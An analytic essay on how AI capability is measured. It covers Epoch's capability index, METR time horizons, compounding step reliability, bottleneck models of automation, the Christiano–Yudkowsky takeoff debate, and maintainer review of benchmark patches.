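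The Rasch model gets its equal intervals by requiring every benchmark to have the same slope. If two benchmarks have slopes of 1 and 2, a one-unit increase in ability multiplies the odds of success by 2.7 on the first and by 7.4 on the second. To avoid this difference, Epoch AI would have to select benchmarks with nearly identical slopes, and the resulting scale would still only measure success at answering those benchmarks' questions.

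Mokken scaling instead lets each benchmark have its own rising curve, so it can use far more of the data, but it produces only a ranking. The ECI is a compromise between the two approaches, giving benchmarks curves with the same shape but different slopes. Lewis thinks it has the drawbacks of both, because its unit doesn't correspond to a fixed change in the odds of success or measure the underlying ability.

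The psychologist Joel Michell criticizes his field more broadly for presuming that traits such as intelligence are quantities because its statistical models treat them that way. In one of his puzzles, which Lewis recounts, each test question discriminates perfectly, so everyone above a certain ability passes it and everyone below that ability fails. Someone who passes the ten easiest questions is then better than someone who passes only nine, but the answers contain no information about how far apart the questions are in difficulty. It seems odd that a better test would destroy the interval scale, and this raises the suspicion that the scale never existed.

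Lewis's possible reply is that a question with a sharp threshold may not be a better measurement, because it gives less information than one on which success becomes gradually more likely. This reply works only if the gradual rise reflects ability. If the rise comes from careless mistakes or badly written questions, the intervals measure noise.

### Joining easy tests to hard ones

Schools face a similar difficulty when they track children over many years, because no single test suits both a six-year-old and a sixteen-year-old. Joining tests of different levels into one scale is called vertical scaling. Depending on the method, the scale may stretch or shrink at the upper end, so the same children can appear to learn faster or slower as they grow up. Lewis says there is little basis for choosing between the methods. Test makers may have hundreds of questions and thousands of people answering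 each one, while Epoch AI has a few dozen benchmarks and about 200 models, with limited overlap between the easy benchmarks and the hard ones.

Saturation weakens the links further because, as Epoch AI explains, a benchmark can compare only models in the middle of its curve. Under the equation, if a benchmark has 100 independent questions of equal difficulty and a slope of 1, chance alone gives the inferred capability a standard error of 0.2 units at a score of 50% and 0.7 units at 98%. A perfect score would place the model infinitely far above the benchmark.

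Errors in the answer key cause even more trouble near the top. Suppose 5% of the key's answers are wrong, so a flawless model scores 95%. A model that scores 94% appears to be 2.8 units above the benchmark, but if we correct for the errors by counting its score as 94 out of 95, it is 4.5 units above. The same errors matter much less for a model that scores 50%.

*A benchmark is a sensor* describes the trade-off this creates for test designers. A benchmark with 1,000 questions of about the same difficulty is very sensitive to small differences between models near that level, but not to differences elsewhere. Spreading the questions over many levels covers more models but leaves few questions at each, so the results are noisier. Most models score near the bottom when a benchmark is new, and Ho and colleagues think this probably makes their method overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks.

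Epoch AI's published 90% intervals are wider for the strongest models. In the September 2026 data, the interval is 2.3 points wide for GPT-5.1, at 149.6, and 6.4 for Claude Fable 5, at 162.5. Saturation may contribute, but so does the choice of reference models. GPT-5 is fixed at exactly 150, so scores close to it are less uncertain than scores far away. The March 2023 version of GPT-4, at the low end of the scale, has an interval more than 9 points wide.

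Combining benchmarks into one index also assumes that they all measure the same ability. Ho and colleagues found that one capability number per model predicted most benchmark scores well, but there were some exceptions. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. If the hardest benchmarks mostly test coding, a model that is unusually good at coding will score higher on the index partly because of which benchmarks were included.

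One early result doesn't fit well with Epoch AI's claim that index points are evenly spaced in "impressiveness". When Ho and colleagues included older models, an early version of GPT-3 scored 1.01, GPT-4 scored 1.62 and GPT-5 scored 2.61. The gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 was about 1.6 times the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4, although many people found GPT-5 the less impressive advance.

Ho and colleagues suggest that people had already got used to models such as GPT-4o and o3 by the time GPT-5 came out, or that the estimates for the oldest models are unreliable because there is so little data on them. Lewis's simpler explanation is that the sizes of the steps come from the modelling assumptions, so nothing guarantees that they match people's impressions. If impressiveness means how impressed people are, the result is only weak evidence against Epoch AI's claim, because people's reactions also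 depend on what they expected.

### Whether hours are a better unit

METR's time horizon avoids one of these difficulties, because METR measures the difficulty of its tasks separately. As Lewis presents it, the formula is:

P(success) = σ(α(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for a task, h is the AI model's 50% time horizon, and α is the slope. When t equals h, the logarithms cancel and the chance of success is 50%. The formula has the same form as Epoch AI's, with log h as the capability and log t as the difficulty. METR has human times for the tasks, so it only has to fit h and α for each AI model.

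Suppose a model has a horizon of two hours and a slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length. The formula predicts success on 65% of one-hour tasks, 35% of four-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks. Requiring success on 80% of tasks gives a much shorter horizon. The unit is a doubling of the time a task takes a human, and it doesn't depend on a pair of reference models.

METR combines three sets of tasks to cover a range of lengths. Roughly the shortest quarter are Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), which are small single steps in software work. Most of the rest are Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks (HCAST), which involve many steps. METR added longer tasks and removed some flawed ones for the January 2026 version of the suite, according to *METR time horizons now 10x year*.

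Lewis found that a model's horizon doubles for about every 6 percentage points added to its total score on this suite. This follows from the formula, in which a model's ability is log h. METR tests each model on all the tasks, so the number of successes contains almost all the information about the model's ability. The 6-point figure depends on the mix of tasks. If each doubling of task length covers about 6% of the suite, a model whose horizon doubles gains about 6 points.

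At this rate, a model that scores 70% has ten times the time horizon of one that scores 50%. Lewis doubts that anyone would call one software engineer ten times as capable as another for the same difference in score. METR's chart shows horizons in hours growing exponentially, but the same models' total scores follow a nearly straight line up to 2024 and a steeper one since, much like the logarithms of their horizons.

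The formula didn't have to fit so well, and Lewis accepts that the link between scores and the logarithm of human time is an empirical finding. He thinks the explanation lies in how people work. His suggestion is that the time a person needs for a task grows exponentially with the gap between its difficulty and the person's ability:

t = 10^(difficulty − human ability)

If we put this into METR's formula, the AI model's capability on the same difficulty scale is log h plus the ability of the people METR timed. Each doubling of the horizon then adds the same amount of capability, so exponential growth in the horizon means steady growth in capability. It also means a "two-hour task" might take other people one hour or four. Timing more able people would shorten all the horizons by about the same factor but leave the rate of doubling largely unchanged.

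The psychological evidence partly supports him. Studies of people's response times, from quick reactions to untimed online tests, find that the times differ roughly by multiples rather than by fixed amounts, and common statistical models treat differences in ability as multiplying or dividing the time. METR also found that its own engineers were about ten times faster than its test participants on tasks that involved maintaining METR's code, though familiarity with the code could explain much of that. But these studies don't measure difficulty independently of time, so they show only that the logarithm of time is a convenient scale for difficulty. Someone who defines difficulty in hours can describe the same results.

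The case for using hours as the unit is that they measure the time work takes. A manager who can hand over ten hours of work instead of one may well care about the nine extra hours, whatever scale psychologists prefer for ability. Our sense of progress could also be misleading, because people perceive brightness and loudness on roughly logarithmic scales and perhaps perceive intelligence that way too. In that case, steady gains on a maths test would reflect exponential gains in capability.

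Lewis replies that treating capability as linear in hours has odd consequences. The time horizon more than doubled between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, so this one update would have added more capability than the whole history of AI up to Opus 4.5. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would be about 30 times as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, whereas it is 1.6 times as large on Ho and colleagues' index. A child who progresses from times tables to a doctorate would also have to become many orders of magnitude better at maths.

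These examples are a good reason not to measure intelligence in hours. They matter less to someone who wants to know how much work an AI model can take on, since that amount may have more than doubled. But a longer horizon doesn't guarantee such an increase, because METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. Taking logarithms doesn't solve the problem, because Fithian found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes.

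The two measures agree closely. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line between their capability estimates and the logarithm of the time horizon, using about 60% of the models, and got an R² of 0.85 when they tested it on the rest. The median R² was 0.62 for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data for the same test, so the combined index is clearly useful for predicting horizons. This agreement doesn't show that equal steps on either measure represent equal steps in capability.

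### Whether AI progress sped up in 2024

The dispute over spacing matters most for claims about acceleration, because a change in the size of the unit looks the same as a change in the pace of progress. Epoch AI says that changes in the index's slope indicate faster or slower progress. By that standard, Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that progress sped up from about 8 points a year before April 2024 to about 15 after.

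The first evidence of an acceleration was fairly weak. Ho and colleagues found that frontier capability grew 1.95 times as fast after April 2024, just short of their twofold threshold for detecting an acceleration. When they ran the method on simulated data with no acceleration, it detected one 38% of the time on average, so they recommend using it only to flag possible changes. METR also noted a possible speed-up in 2024 in its original report, but based on only six data points.

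Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of capability and compared how well each curve predicted results it hadn't been fitted to. The ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and an index of maths benchmarks showed strong evidence of acceleration. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, did not.

Epoch AI attributes the change to reasoning models. In its September 2026 analysis, the best reasoning models gained 14 points a year and the best non-reasoning models gained 6. However, the non-reasoning trend runs only from March 2023 to February 2025, and Epoch AI counts every later model as a reasoning model. The analysis therefore partly compares an earlier period with a later one. The break in the index also comes about five months before the first reasoning models. The break in the time horizon, in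 October 2024, fits the explanation better.

Lewis proposes that the tests may have caused some or all of the apparent acceleration. His argument is easiest to follow for time horizons. Suppose one model gets each step of a task right 90% of the time and another 95%. On single-step tasks, they score 5 points apart. On tasks with ten independent steps, they score 35% and 60%, a gap of 25 points. Longer tasks separate the models more, so steady gains in reliability raise scores faster once models move from SWAA's short tasks to HCAST's longer ones. The trend in METR's raw scores bends upward at about 25%, roughly where SWAA ends.

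METR's formula has a slope for each AI model but not for each set of tasks, so it can't correct for this difference. As further evidence, Lewis points out that if we edit the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeds at all the short tasks it failed, its 50% horizon falls by about a quarter. The extra successes make the fitted curve steeper, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length. This drop despite better performance suggests that one curve doesn't fit both sets of tasks well.

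Sharper benchmarks alone don't explain the break in the ECI, because the fit gives each benchmark its own slope and can allow for differences in sharpness. Lewis therefore also claims that the newer tests changed what the index measures. Many benchmarks from 2024 onward focus on maths, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. If these benchmarks made the index depend more on reasoning, reasoning models would appear to improve faster than they really did.

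Several patterns fit this explanation. Benchmarks released from 2024 onward have about 1.5 times the average discrimination of older ones, or about twice if the fit does not penalise extreme values. WeirdML, which showed no acceleration, is a single benchmark with relatively low discrimination. The one benchmark in the maths index from before 2024 has 30% to 40% lower discrimination than the newer ones. Lewis admits that the evidence is far from conclusive. Newer benchmarks may discriminate better and the fit may have handled this correctly, or the older ones may have low estimated discrimination because most of the models in the data are too strong for them.

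Ho and colleagues ran two relevant checks, but neither settles the question. They refitted the index 100 times with random sets of benchmarks left out, and the rate of progress stayed near 0.55 units a year. But random subsets would still have the same shift towards reasoning over time. They also found that estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on benchmarks for which AI companies had reported results than on those for which they hadn't. That difference is less than three months of progress and wasn't statistically significant. This is some evidence against heavy optimisation for particular tests, but the comparison used only benchmarks from 2024 or later, so it can't show what changed that year.

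A more recent case suggests that the choice of benchmarks can affect a trend. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reports that outside estimates put Claude Mythos on trend on Epoch AI's index, but on a version that Anthropic runs, it looked like about six months of progress in two months. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's version contains more coding and agent tasks, though he couldn't get a clear explanation. The website Globaia reports that METR used Anthropic's version for the benchmark trend in an assessment of AI research at Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026.

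Two checks could help separate the two explanations of the 2024 break. The reader who questioned Lewis about the shared curve suggested refitting the index with other link functions, or scoring each model only on benchmarks that already existed when it came out. If the acceleration disappeared, that would be strong evidence that the benchmarks had produced it. Lewis expects the acceleration to survive a change of link function and to shrink only a little with the older benchmarks. He wouldn't regard that as proof that it was real, because the remaining benchmarks could still share the same distortion.

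He also suggested choosing benchmarks with equal discrimination, or rating each benchmark by how much reasoning it requires and checking whether the break disappears after adjusting for that. All of these tests would leave Epoch AI with less data, so a real acceleration could become hard to detect. Even if adjusting for reasoning removed the break, people could disagree about what that meant. Lewis concedes that harder and more important work may depend more on reasoning, in which case an index that shifts towards reasoning could still measure the capability that matters.

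## Why steady gains can produce sudden changes in practical use

Most useful work takes several steps, and a mistake at any of them can spoil the result. If a task needs k steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and one failed step ruins the whole, then:

chance of completing the task = p^k

An AI agent that succeeds at each step with probability p = 0.90 completes 12% of 20-step tasks. At p = 0.99, it completes 82%, so a gain of nine percentage points per step turns an agent that usually fails into one that usually succeeds.

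| Success on each step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 1% | 0% |
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 1% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

How sudden this looks depends on how p changes over time. If p rises by one point a year from 0.90, success on 20-step tasks takes nine years to climb from 12% to 82%, which most people would call gradual. If the error rate instead starts at 32% per step and halves every year, success goes from almost nothing to 3%, 19%, 44%, 67% and 82% in successive years, so most of the change happens within three or four years.

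A 200-step task follows nearly the same curve about three years and four months later. If the error rate halves steadily, going from 10% success to 90% takes about four and a half halvings, however long the task is. Longer tasks therefore become feasible later, but no more suddenly. This rise takes a year and a half if errors halve every four months, and four and a half years if they halve every year.

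The formula assumes that steps fail independently, with the same probability on every task. In practice, some tasks suit an agent and others don't. An agent might get every step right on half of its tasks and 80% of steps right on the other half. Its average step accuracy is then 90%, but it completes 51% of 20-step tasks, compared with the 12% the formula predicts. Raising accuracy on the weaker half to 98% brings the average to 99% and the completion rate to 83%. This nine-point gain in average accuracy adds 33 points to the completion rate instead of the predicted 70.

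METR's data partly fit this pattern. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites a finding by Drew Nguyen and William Fithian that an AI model's repeated runs at a task all had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the runs were independent. Some tasks were evidently much easier for the agents than others of similar length.

The formula also assumes that agents never recover from errors. An agent with p = 0.90 that gets one more try at each error it notices completes 32% of 20-step tasks if it notices half of its errors, and 68% if it notices nine in ten. METR's original paper on time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes. An agent could therefore get much better at long tasks while its first attempts hardly improve, and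 a test of single steps would not show this. An agent may also get worse as it has more to keep track of, in which case p^k overestimates its success on long tasks.

Only steps that depend on one another count towards k. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. An agent that solves 90% of such problems gets about 900 right, and the roughly 100 failures don't affect the rest.

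### All-or-nothing scoring and "emergent" abilities

The same arithmetic applies inside a test. Imagine a benchmark on which a language model has to multiply two numbers, and the answer has ten digits. If the benchmark gives a mark only when every digit is right, the score is about p^10, where p is the chance of getting each digit right:

| Digits right | Whole answers right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
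| 70% | 3% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

A model that gets half of the digits right would probably score zero on a test of 100 such problems if only fully correct answers counted. On a chart of these scores, several generations of models would appear to have no ability, and then the ability would seem to appear suddenly.

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. They concluded that extrapolating the performance of smaller models isn't enough to predict such abilities, and asked whether further scaling would produce more of them.

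In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues traced many of the jumps to all-or-nothing scoring. When they scored the same kind of output with measures that gave partial credit, progress looked much smoother. On this account, the underlying skill had been improving all along, but the improvement didn't show in the scores until the models could get whole answers right.

The reply explains many of the jumps, but it only partly solves the forecasting problem. In the multiplication example, someone who tracked accuracy on single digits in small models could have predicted when models would start getting whole answers right. Making the same prediction for a working computer program is much harder, because a program has no obvious number of steps and there is no natural way to give partial credit. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a later survey, still discusses whether these abilities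 really exist. It also describes abrupt improvements on particular tasks as models grow, and says they are hard to predict from smaller models.

A jump that comes from the scoring rule can also be real for the user. Someone who asks for a ten-digit account number can't use nine correct digits, so all-or-nothing scoring is right for that person, and a model whose score rises from 3% to 90% has gone from useless to fairly useful. With a draft translation, the user benefits from each correct sentence and can fix the others, so partial credit is closer to what the draft is worth. Partial credit is usually better for predicting progress, but the value of that progress depends on whether the user can use a nearly correct answer.

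### Half-lives and the length of tasks

METR's data include how long each task takes humans, so they show how quickly AI agents' success rates fall as tasks get longer. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed explaining this decline by assuming that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute a human would need for the task. The agent's success rate then halves each time the task lengthens by a fixed amount, as in radioactive decay, and its 50% time horizon is its half-life.

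This is p^k without the need to decide what counts as a step. If the failure rate is λ, the chance of completing a task of length t is:

S(t) = e^(−λt)

Setting this equal to a required success rate p gives the time horizon at that rate:

T_p = −ln(p) / λ

Dividing one horizon by another cancels λ, so the ratio is the same for every agent:

T_80 / T_50 = ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) ≈ 0.32

The ratio follows because three stretches of work, each with an 80% chance of success, have a 0.8³, or about 51%, chance of all succeeding. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

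High reliability is very expensive under this model. Here is what it implies for an agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours, and how long each horizon takes to reach a length that the 50% horizon has already reached:

| Required success | Longest task | Delay if horizons double every 7 months | Delay if they double every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.2 hours | 11 months | 7 months |
| 90% | 91 minutes | 19 months | 11 months |
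| 99% | 9 minutes | 43 months | 24 months |
| 99.9% | 52 seconds | 66 months | 38 months |

Ord used the seven-month doubling time and rounded these delays to about one, two, four and six years. Two firms with the same ten-hour task could therefore start using AI years apart if one can tolerate frequent failures and the other needs 99% success.

When Ord proposed the constant-failure-rate model, the best agent in METR's data was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon was 0.25, reasonably close to the predicted 0.32 given how noisy the estimates are. Claude Opus 4.5 fits much worse. On METR's original suite, its 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, the highest METR had published at the time. But The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported an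 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models, which makes the ratio 0.09. With a constant failure rate, the 80% horizon would have been 93 minutes.

Judging by its published 50% and 80% horizons, Opus 4.5 would have been a large advance for someone who could tolerate failure half the time, but no advance for someone who needed 80% success. Neither figure is precise, however. METR (2026) gave a 95% confidence interval for the 50% horizon of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR also fits a single two-parameter curve to all of a model's results, so the 80% horizon isn't an independent measurement. Doing better on very long tasks can flatten the curve and lower the 80% horizon, even if the model did no worse on short tasks.

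A few failures on easy tasks also flatten the curve. METR (2026) found that removing these failures from Claude Opus 4.6's results nearly doubles its 80% horizon, to over two hours, and lowers its 50% horizon by a quarter. The 80% horizon therefore rises from about a tenth of the 50% horizon to more than a fifth. For recent models, fitting other reasonable curves raises the 80% horizon by up to 100% and lowers the 50% horizon by up to 35%.

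Errors in the human working times exaggerate the gap as well. METR tentatively estimates that correcting for them would cut the best models' 50% horizons by about 30% and raise their 80% horizons by about 20%, though it can't rule out much larger or smaller effects. Corrections of that size would raise the ratio for Opus 4.5 to about 0.16, still only half the ratio expected from a constant failure rate.

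### Whether the failure rate is constant

One explanation for low ratios is that agents fail mostly at the start of a task and become steadier later. Hamilton (2026) tested this with a Weibull curve, which engineers use to describe how machines fail:

S(t) = e^(−(t/c)^κ)

Here c sets the time scale, and κ determines how the failure rate changes during the task. The rate is constant if κ = 1, and the curve then matches Ord's. The rate falls over time if κ is below 1 and rises if κ is above 1. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon becomes 0.32^(1/κ), or 0.15 for κ = 0.6.

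Hamilton's estimates of κ were below 1 for every AI model, and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones. For the people who attempted METR's tasks, κ was about 0.37. This fits an earlier observation by Ord. People succeeded at about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. With a constant failure rate, they would have succeeded at about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded at more than 20%. One possible reason is that people are better than AI models at correcting their earlier mistakes.

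These results led Ord to write in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) that the failure rate probably isn't constant after all. Opus 4.5 still puzzled him. Its ratio of 0.09 would require a κ of about 0.48, closer to the human value, and he had expected the fit to give a similar figure, but the fitted κ was similar to those of other AI models. He suspected that there was too little data on any single model.

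Weibull curves fit METR's results about as well as METR's own curve. In Hamilton's comparison, each curve fit better for seven AI models. The two give similar estimates for tasks near the 50% horizon but very different ones at high reliability. According to Ord, the 99% horizon is only a twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under METR's. A firm that needs 99% success cannot tell from these data which estimate is right.

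METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take around 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with almost no faulty ones, so more runs of the existing tasks wouldn't be enough. If 2% of the tasks were faulty, even a perfect agent would score 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would appear to be zero.

The failure rate may only appear to decline, a possibility Ord raised in 2025. Suppose the failure rate is constant within every task, but half of the tasks are easy, with a half-life of 10 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 1 hour. Overall success is then 41% on four-hour tasks and 29% on eight-hour tasks, whereas a single constant failure rate for all tasks would give only 17% on the eight-hour tasks (41% squared). The agent seems to become steadier on long tasks because almost all of its successes there are on the easy kind.

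Zhao proves that METR's curves can't separate the two explanations and uses repeated runs instead. If the failure rate is constant within each task, the chance that two independent runs of a task both succeed equals the chance that one run succeeds at a task twice as long. Two successes are more likely than that if the rate rises during a task, and less likely if it falls.

None of Zhao's main tests found a falling rate. In METR's original data, pairs of runs from different batches gave evidence against a constant or falling rate for the five strongest models. The evidence was weaker in the newer suite, where only three of the five strong models with suitable data showed the same pattern, and none of ten did when Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed people on.

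These tests depend on several assumptions that can't be verified from the data, including that a long task is like a short one continued for longer. AI assistants also did much of the mathematics, although Zhao reports personally checking it. The study is a good reason not to conclude from METR's curves that agents get steadier as they work, but it is much weaker evidence that they get worse. Finding out whether they do either would require giving agents the same task at several lengths.

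### Bottlenecks in jobs

In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer proposed a version of p^k for whole jobs and firms. He called it the O-ring model, after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In this model, a product's value depends on the quality of every task multiplied together, so a cheap part can ruin an expensive product.

The value of automating one task well depends on how well people or machines do the others. Suppose a product is good only if ten tasks all succeed, and an AI system raises the success rate of one of them from 50% to 100%. If the other nine each succeed 99% of the time, the share of good products rises from 46% to 91%. If they each succeed 80% of the time, it rises only from 7% to 13%. The same improvement in AI produces nearly seven times as large an increase in the first case.

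Time produces a similar effect even if nothing ever goes wrong. If AI takes over a share s of the work and does it instantly, people still have to do the remaining 1 − s. The most that the whole job can speed up is:

maximum speed-up = 1 / (1 − s)

Automating half of a job at most doubles its speed. Automating 80% makes it up to 5 times as fast, 90% up to 10 times, and 99% up to 100 times. The maximum speed rises by only 11% with the first ten points of automation, but doubles between 80% and 90%. Steady growth in the automated share therefore has little visible effect for a long time and a very large effect near the end.

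The formula assumes that the rest of the job takes as long as before. METR's note on limitations gives a reason to expect it to take longer, which is that an agent that needs help half as often may fail in more complicated ways, so each failure takes a person longer to fix. On the other hand, people can spend the time they save on the tasks they keep. Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb built a 2026 O-ring model around this possibility, in which firms automate several tasks at once rather than one at a time.

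People may also have to check the automated work. If checking takes a share c of the time that the work itself used to take, the maximum speed-up falls to:

1 / ((1 − s) + cs)

If checking the AI's work takes 20% as long as doing it by hand (c = 0.2), automating 90% of a job makes it at most 3.6 times as fast, compared with 10 times without checking. Automating the whole job raises that limit to 5 times, and better AI can't raise it further while people still check everything just as slowly. The largest gain comes when people stop checking, which depends on whether they trust the system and who is liable if it fails.

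### How the cost of checking creates thresholds

A person who hands a task to AI has to decide whether checking the result is quicker than doing the work. Suppose the work takes m minutes by hand, checking one AI attempt takes v minutes, and an attempt succeeds with probability q. If the person keeps asking until an attempt passes the check, the expected time is v/q, so using AI saves time only when:

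q > v/m

If a report takes an hour to write and 15 minutes to check, using AI saves time on average once it succeeds more than 25% of the time. If checking takes 50 minutes, AI has to succeed more than 83% of the time. A person who cares only about time would switch from never using AI to always using it when its success rate passes the threshold.

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) extends this to a job with several steps in a fixed order. A firm can have AI do a run of neighbouring steps and have a person check only the last result instead of every step. This means fewer checks, but the run succeeds only if every step does, so its chance of success is the product of the steps' chances, or p^k if each of the k steps has the same chance p.

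They give an example with three steps:

| Step | Time by hand | Time to check | AI success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| Second | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| Third | 8 | 4 | 90% |

If each step is assigned separately, a person should do the first two and AI the third, at a total cost of 35.4. If AI does all three and a person checks only the end result, each attempt succeeds about 26% of the time, but checking costs only 4, so the expected cost per success is 15.6. AI is given the second step, even though it usually fails at it, because otherwise a person would have to do or check the expensive first step.

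Another of their examples is a job with two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. Each of the better steps takes 8 units of time to do by hand and 6 to check. If these two steps are apart in the workflow, AI is worth using only if it succeeds at each more than 75% of the time. If they are next to each other, one check covers both, and the threshold falls to 61%. At a 70% success rate, a firm with the steps apart still uses no AI, while a firm with them next to each other has handed over half of its steps, even though a benchmark score would be the same for both.

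How people work changes abruptly at these thresholds, but a firm that always picks the cheapest arrangement sees its costs start to fall there rather than drop all at once. At 61%, the two neighbouring steps cost the same whether people or AI do them. At 70%, AI saves 3.8 out of 16, and at 80%, 6.6. Measured AI use could therefore jump in a month when measured productivity does not change. In the model, better AI may bring little benefit for a while and then suddenly bring more with each further improvement.

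The evidence so far supports the idea that AI takes on steps in chains better than the idea that its use shifts suddenly. Demirer and colleagues combined a US database of the tasks in each occupation with ratings of what AI can do and records of what people use Claude for. They took the order of the steps partly from documented business processes and partly from a language model. AI did neighbouring steps far more often than chance would predict, and similar steps were more likely to go to AI when their neighbours did. These patterns fit the model, but the study compares different workflows rather than following firms as AI improves, so it doesn't show any firm crossing a threshold.

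The model also assumes that a check always catches a failure. METR notes that some tasks are hard to verify and costly to get wrong, and are worth automating only if AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. Such a threshold could arise if automating a task saves $100 of labour and an unnoticed failure costs $5,000. AI would then break even when it fails 2% of the time, or slightly more often if people also make mistakes.

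If the task has 20 steps, a 98% success rate requires about 99.9% reliability on each step. At 99.8%, the agent would fail 4% of the time, and those failures would cost the firm an average of about $200 per task, more than the $100 it saves by using the agent. At 99.95%, they would cost about $50. So a firm could sensibly refuse to use the agent at 99.8% and use it for everything at 99.95%, although most benchmarks couldn't detect the difference.

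### Christiano and Yudkowsky on smooth trends

A threshold in one job doesn't necessarily cause a jump across the economy. If firms have different thresholds, they cross them at different times, and total use rises smoothly. AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this in September 2021, and MIRI, the institute where Yudkowsky works, published the transcript (MIRI 2021). They started from Christiano's 2018 essay. *Takeoff Speeds* predicts that world output will double over a full four-year period before it first doubles in a single year.

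Christiano's case is based on competition. Before anyone builds an AI system with an enormous effect, somebody will probably have built a slightly worse one with a slightly smaller effect. If a small improvement would be worth a lot of money, many people will look for it and use up the easy gains. Large leaps happen in technology, but mostly in fields where few people work and little money is at stake.

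Christiano also had an answer to the bottleneck formula. The speed-up near full automation is so large only if people remain indispensable until the end. He expected that the last people to leave a process would be improving its output only modestly by then, because AI could already do their part somewhat less well. A firm that can use a fast but mediocre program instead of a slow expert for the last 5% of the work doesn't have to wait for a perfect program.

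Yudkowsky accepted that some measurements of AI improve smoothly, such as how well a model predicts the next word. But he argued that nobody could say beforehand which abilities would appear at which point on the curve, so a smooth curve was poor evidence of smooth effects. In his example of human evolution, our ancestors' brains grew gradually and chimpanzees are our close relatives, but only humans built a civilisation, and an observer tracking brain size would have had little warning of it.

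He also thought world output could be a misleading guide. Laws and habits keep new technology out of much of the economy, including housing and medicine, so AI might become very capable while output hardly changed. The effect could then arrive all at once, from a system able to get around those obstacles.

Christiano replied that evolution hadn't been selecting for the ability to make technology, so a modest change in what it selected for could bring large, previously unexploited gains. AI companies, by contrast, are deliberately looking for useful abilities and would have sold the intermediate versions. This difference is real, but it is less reassuring if nobody knows how to look for the important ability. His claim about crowded fields is also hard to test, because if a small group caused a leap with a new technique, someone could say afterwards that the technique was its own uncrowded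 field.

Much of the disagreement is about whether the thresholds are independent. They are spread out if each job needs its own improvement, such as better drawings for architects or better citations for lawyers. AI could cross many of them at about the same time if many jobs need the same improvement. That improvement could plausibly be noticing one's own mistakes, which would help with nearly every long task. The agent that got 90% of steps right went from completing 12% of 20-step tasks to 68% by catching nine in ten of its errors and retrying those steps once.

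## How test results compare with judgments of real work

Most of the tests described so far use a program to check whether an AI agent has finished a task. The people who receive the work have other standards, such as whether a colleague can maintain the code or whether readers can follow the chart. They reject some work that passes the tests, so anyone using the score to measure useful work has to discount it.

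For trends, the size of the discount matters less than whether it changes. Suppose test scores rise from 40% to 60% to 80% over three years, and people accept 20% of the work in the first year. Acceptance could then develop in several ways:

| Test score | Always 20 points below the score | Always half the score | A falling share of the score | A rising share of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
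| 60% | 40% | 30% | 24% | 36% |
| 80% | 60% | 40% | 24% | 60% |

If a test score rises 20 points a year and acceptance is always a fixed number of points lower, acceptance also rises 20 points a year. If acceptance is always half the score, it rises 10 points a year, still in a straight line and at the same percentage rate as the score. If that fraction changes over time, the score no longer tracks the trend in acceptance, which may stall while scores keep climbing.

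If both discounts stayed constant, people would still reject 20% of the work in one case and half of it in the other, even from an AI with a perfect test score. Both discounts would eventually have to shrink for AI work to become reliable.

### Code that passes the tests but fails review

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 reported problems from 12 open-source software projects. An agent edits a project's code, and an automated grader runs tests to check the fix. A score of 60% means that the agent's fixes passed the tests for 60% of the problems. In March 2026, METR published a study of whether the agent could also resolve that share of such problems in practice. METR asked the projects' maintainers whether they would accept the changes.

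Four maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest, reviewed 296 changes that five AI models had written for 95 of the problems. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already adopted. They were not told who or what had written any of the changes.

The human-written changes show how much of the rejection comes from reviewers' differing tastes. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these changes, although the projects had originally accepted them all. METR therefore divided every acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a raw rate of 34% gets an adjusted rate of 50%.

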